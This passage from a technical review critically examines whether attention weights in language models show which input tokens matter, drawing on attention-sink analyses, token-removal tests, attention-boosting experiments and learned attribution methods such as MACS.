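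In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the contribution. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the shares were 63.2% and 24.3%.

The sink also makes attention look more selective than it is. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average entropy of the attention weights is 1.21, equivalent to an even split over about 3 positions. Excluding the first token raises it to 2.61, equivalent to about 14 positions. Attention weights alone account for 8% of the variation in contributions for the first token and 45% for the other tokens. For the other tokens, attention weights multiplied by the cosine account for 83%.

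### The removal test, with and without sinks

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures for ranking tokens to find out which best identifies the ones a model needs: attention weight, attention weight multiplied by vector length, that product divided by the length of the output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. Each token's score in a head is its average over all later positions, so the test evaluates how much attention a token receives over a whole text, not the heat map for a single prediction.

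The researchers set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, letting each change affect later layers, and measured how much perplexity rose. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. If a ranking is good, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and only a little in the second. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and the texts were school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), cut to at most 512 tokens.

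On GSM8K, contribution weights did best in all four models at every removal rate. Raw attention was the worst of the four rankings, and adding the cosine brought the largest improvement. The results on FineWeb-Edu were similar, except that attention in DeepSeek-7B followed a different curve before it ranked last. With Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenters also removed low-ranked tokens during exam questions (MMLU), pronoun puzzles (Winogrande) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They could remove more tokens before accuracy fell when they ranked them by contribution weight.

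The comparison partly favours the winning ranking, because the intervention deletes value vectors and that ranking includes their length and direction. It therefore contains information about what the deletion will do, which attention weights lack. But this lack is also the objection to treating attention weights as a measure of importance. A more serious problem is that none of the four rankings is random, so the test shows that attention does worse than the alternatives but not whether it does better than chance.

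All these results exclude sinks, because Cunningham and Muça Cirone never removed a token whose vector was almost parallel to the opening marker's (a cosine above 0.95). In an appendix, they repeated the test without this restriction. Removing the tokens with the most attention then made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contributions damaged them more gradually.

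Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as a failure of attention, because attention ranks meaningless tokens as the most critical. But by their rule for the test, a larger rise in perplexity means a more faithful ranking, so attention's ranking would be the most faithful. Excluding sinks is reasonable for finding out which words a model used, and the line-break experiment supports doing so. It is still a decision about what counts as importance, and the order of the rankings depends on that decision.

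Contribution weights can miss a sink the model needs. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them low. When the experimenters removed low-ranked tokens without protecting sinks, performance dropped early in Qwen3-8B but not in the models with a single sink.

In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the value vector of the first token, the attention sink, to zero in layers 2 to 30 without changing the attention weights. Perplexity rose steadily. They infer that the sink actively cancels information as well as absorbing unused attention. The other tokens' value vectors point slightly towards one another (a cosine of about 0.2) and slightly away from the sink's (about −0.2). Small attention weights on many irrelevant words would therefore add up to a drift in one direction, which the sink counteracts.

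The geometry supports this, although perplexity might also rise because the later layers had never received outputs without the sink's vector. The explanation also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that sink tokens have nearly constant representations and so behave like fixed parameters. Removing a fixed parameter can do a lot of damage, but that damage wouldn't show that the model relied on it as part of the input.

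### Adding attention instead of removing it

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead of removing it. They suspected that function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation, help a model carry context from one part of a sentence to the next. If attention to these tokens is what matters, increasing it should help, so they added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads.

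At the highest setting, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The table shows the effect on degradation, Dangal and Shakya's term for the loss of context with distance.

| Model | Runs | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better on average at 10 to 30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40 to 90 |
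| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that mean attention describes a model's processing without driving it, and that function tokens matter through what their hidden states contain. The evidence is too limited to support such a general conclusion. Each LLaMA result comes from two runs, and Dangal and Shakya call the harm in the larger model preliminary. They checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the intervention may not have shifted attention at 40 to 90 tokens. The paper's only percentage formula for degradation compares attention weights at different distances, so it is unclear how directly the table measures the models' predictions.

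The size of the shift is also puzzling. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. If function tokens had held 10% of a head's attention, their share should have risen to 45%. A rise of only 16 to 24% would make sense if they already held about four fifths of the attention.

Even a clear null result from raising attention weights would be limited evidence, because a model's output may depend on the attention it already gives to a comma without improving when that attention increases. Maka and colleagues therefore tested reductions and increases separately in translation. Raising the weights in every head at once also disrupts heads whose attention to other tokens was useful.

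Another experiment tested how well the models retrieved one of four invented facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the three wrong ones in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya's own figures show that OPT's attention also declines less with distance, so one would expect it to retrieve better, but they describe the result as the opposite of what one would expect from attention. Their case is stronger within each model, since both models retrieved facts more often as the distance grew and attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

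### One embedding, blocked layer by layer

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence that a model can attend heavily to a position without depending on that attention. They compress a text into a single input vector, adjusting the vector until a frozen language model can reproduce the text from it word for word. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,438 tokens on average. When they put this vector in front of a text, it became an attention sink, drawing 20 to 60% of the attention in some layers.

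The compressed vector also made the model worse at using the text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% normally and 40.8% with the compressed vector added, even though the original text was still there. On exam questions that required generated answers, its accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector in the same position did little harm on these questions, so the damage came from what the compressed vector contained.

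Tarasov and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, the large share of attention the vector received, by blocking all attention to it in one layer at a time. Blocking attention in the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the compressed text. Blocking it in any one of the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed almost nothing.

They also blocked layers cumulatively, because other layers might have made up for a single blocked one. When they started from the bottom, blocking the first several layers was enough to restore normal HellaSwag accuracy. When they started from the top, accuracy stayed low through most of the network and recovered only when the blocking reached the early layers. They found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Presumably, the early layers pass the vector's influence on to the other tokens, so later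 attention to the vector adds little. A heat map averaged over layers would mostly reflect this later attention.

Tarasov and colleagues say the concentrated attention is a symptom of the damage, not its cause. The experiment supports this for their compressed vectors, which are unlike anything a model encounters in normal use. Ordinary attention sinks may differ. Removing one can severely impair a model, whereas here even blocking the attention in many late layers at once did no obvious further harm. Another early token may have become the sink instead.

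### Attention weights that do predict removals

Attention weights are more informative when a method learns which heads to use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give each head a coefficient θ and score part s of the input as

score(s) = Σ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers, and Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the words of the response. To learn the coefficients, they take 2,000 examples and remove a random half of the input 32 times from each, blocking attention to the removed parts in every layer and head. The coefficients are the ones that make the scores best predict how the probability of the response changes. This costs about as much as running the model 64,000 times, but afterwards scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

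They tested the scores on new texts with Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model based on Qwen. In one test, they removed the five highest-scoring parts and measured how much the log-probability of the response fell. In the other, they removed random sets of parts and correlated the predicted effects with the actual ones. The learned scores beat both gradients and the plain average of all heads. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

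Averaging attention over all heads can hide what a single head attends to. For example, given a report of an American football game, Phi-3.5-mini answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three field goals, but the average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary word.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers to HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two passages among several distractors. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention did.

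None of this shows that the selected heads themselves influence the output. A head could attend to the right words and have a large coefficient even if other heads produce the effect. Similarly, two of the heads that Maka and colleagues examined attended to relevant words but had no measurable effect.

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduce MACS, which scores input tokens from attention weights without using the results of removals. For each layer, MACS takes the largest weight that any head gives to a token, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. It then multiplies the results for all layers together. The added 0.2 prevents a single layer without attention to the token from reducing its score to almost nothing. A token with a largest weight of 0.5 in each of three layers scores 0.6³, or 0.216. A token with largest weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3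 has the same total but scores 0.178, so the method favours tokens that some head attends to in every layer.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in a passage. The table's first column of figures measures how well each method ranks the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage, with 1 as a perfect score. The second column shows the results of a removal test, which blocks attention to up to 20% of the passage's tokens, starting with either the least or the most important. The score is the difference between these two orders in how closely the new response matches the original. Higher is better in both columns.

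| Method | Finding the answer | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention multiplied through the layers (rollout) | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Perturbing attention scores (AtMan) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

MACS matches relevance propagation on the removal test with far less computation. Rollout also uses only attention weights but barely beats random scores at finding the answer, so how the weights are combined matters a great deal. Rollout adds up every path by which attention could connect two tokens, and Lan and colleagues think the many weak paths obscure the strong ones. Taking the mean over heads instead of the maximum lowered MACS's score for finding the answer only from 0.601 to 0.570, so most of its advantage over rollout probably comes from how it combines the layers.

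The removal test is better evidence about faithfulness than the figures for finding the answer, which depend on the correct answer. Those figures are also generous, because Lan and colleagues take the best result from any point during the response. But the removal test covers only one model and one kind of task, in which the model can often answer by copying a phrase from the passage.

MACS and the learned scores have an advantage over an ordinary heat map of a whole prompt because they rank only selected parts of the input. Lan and colleagues score the words of the passage and leave out special tokens and instructions, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues score parts of the supplied context or of the model's own reasoning. Both exclude the opening marker, which is the main attention sink. But averaging all the heads still worked poorly in Phi-3.5-mini, so excluding that sink isn't enough to make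 raw attention a reliable guide.
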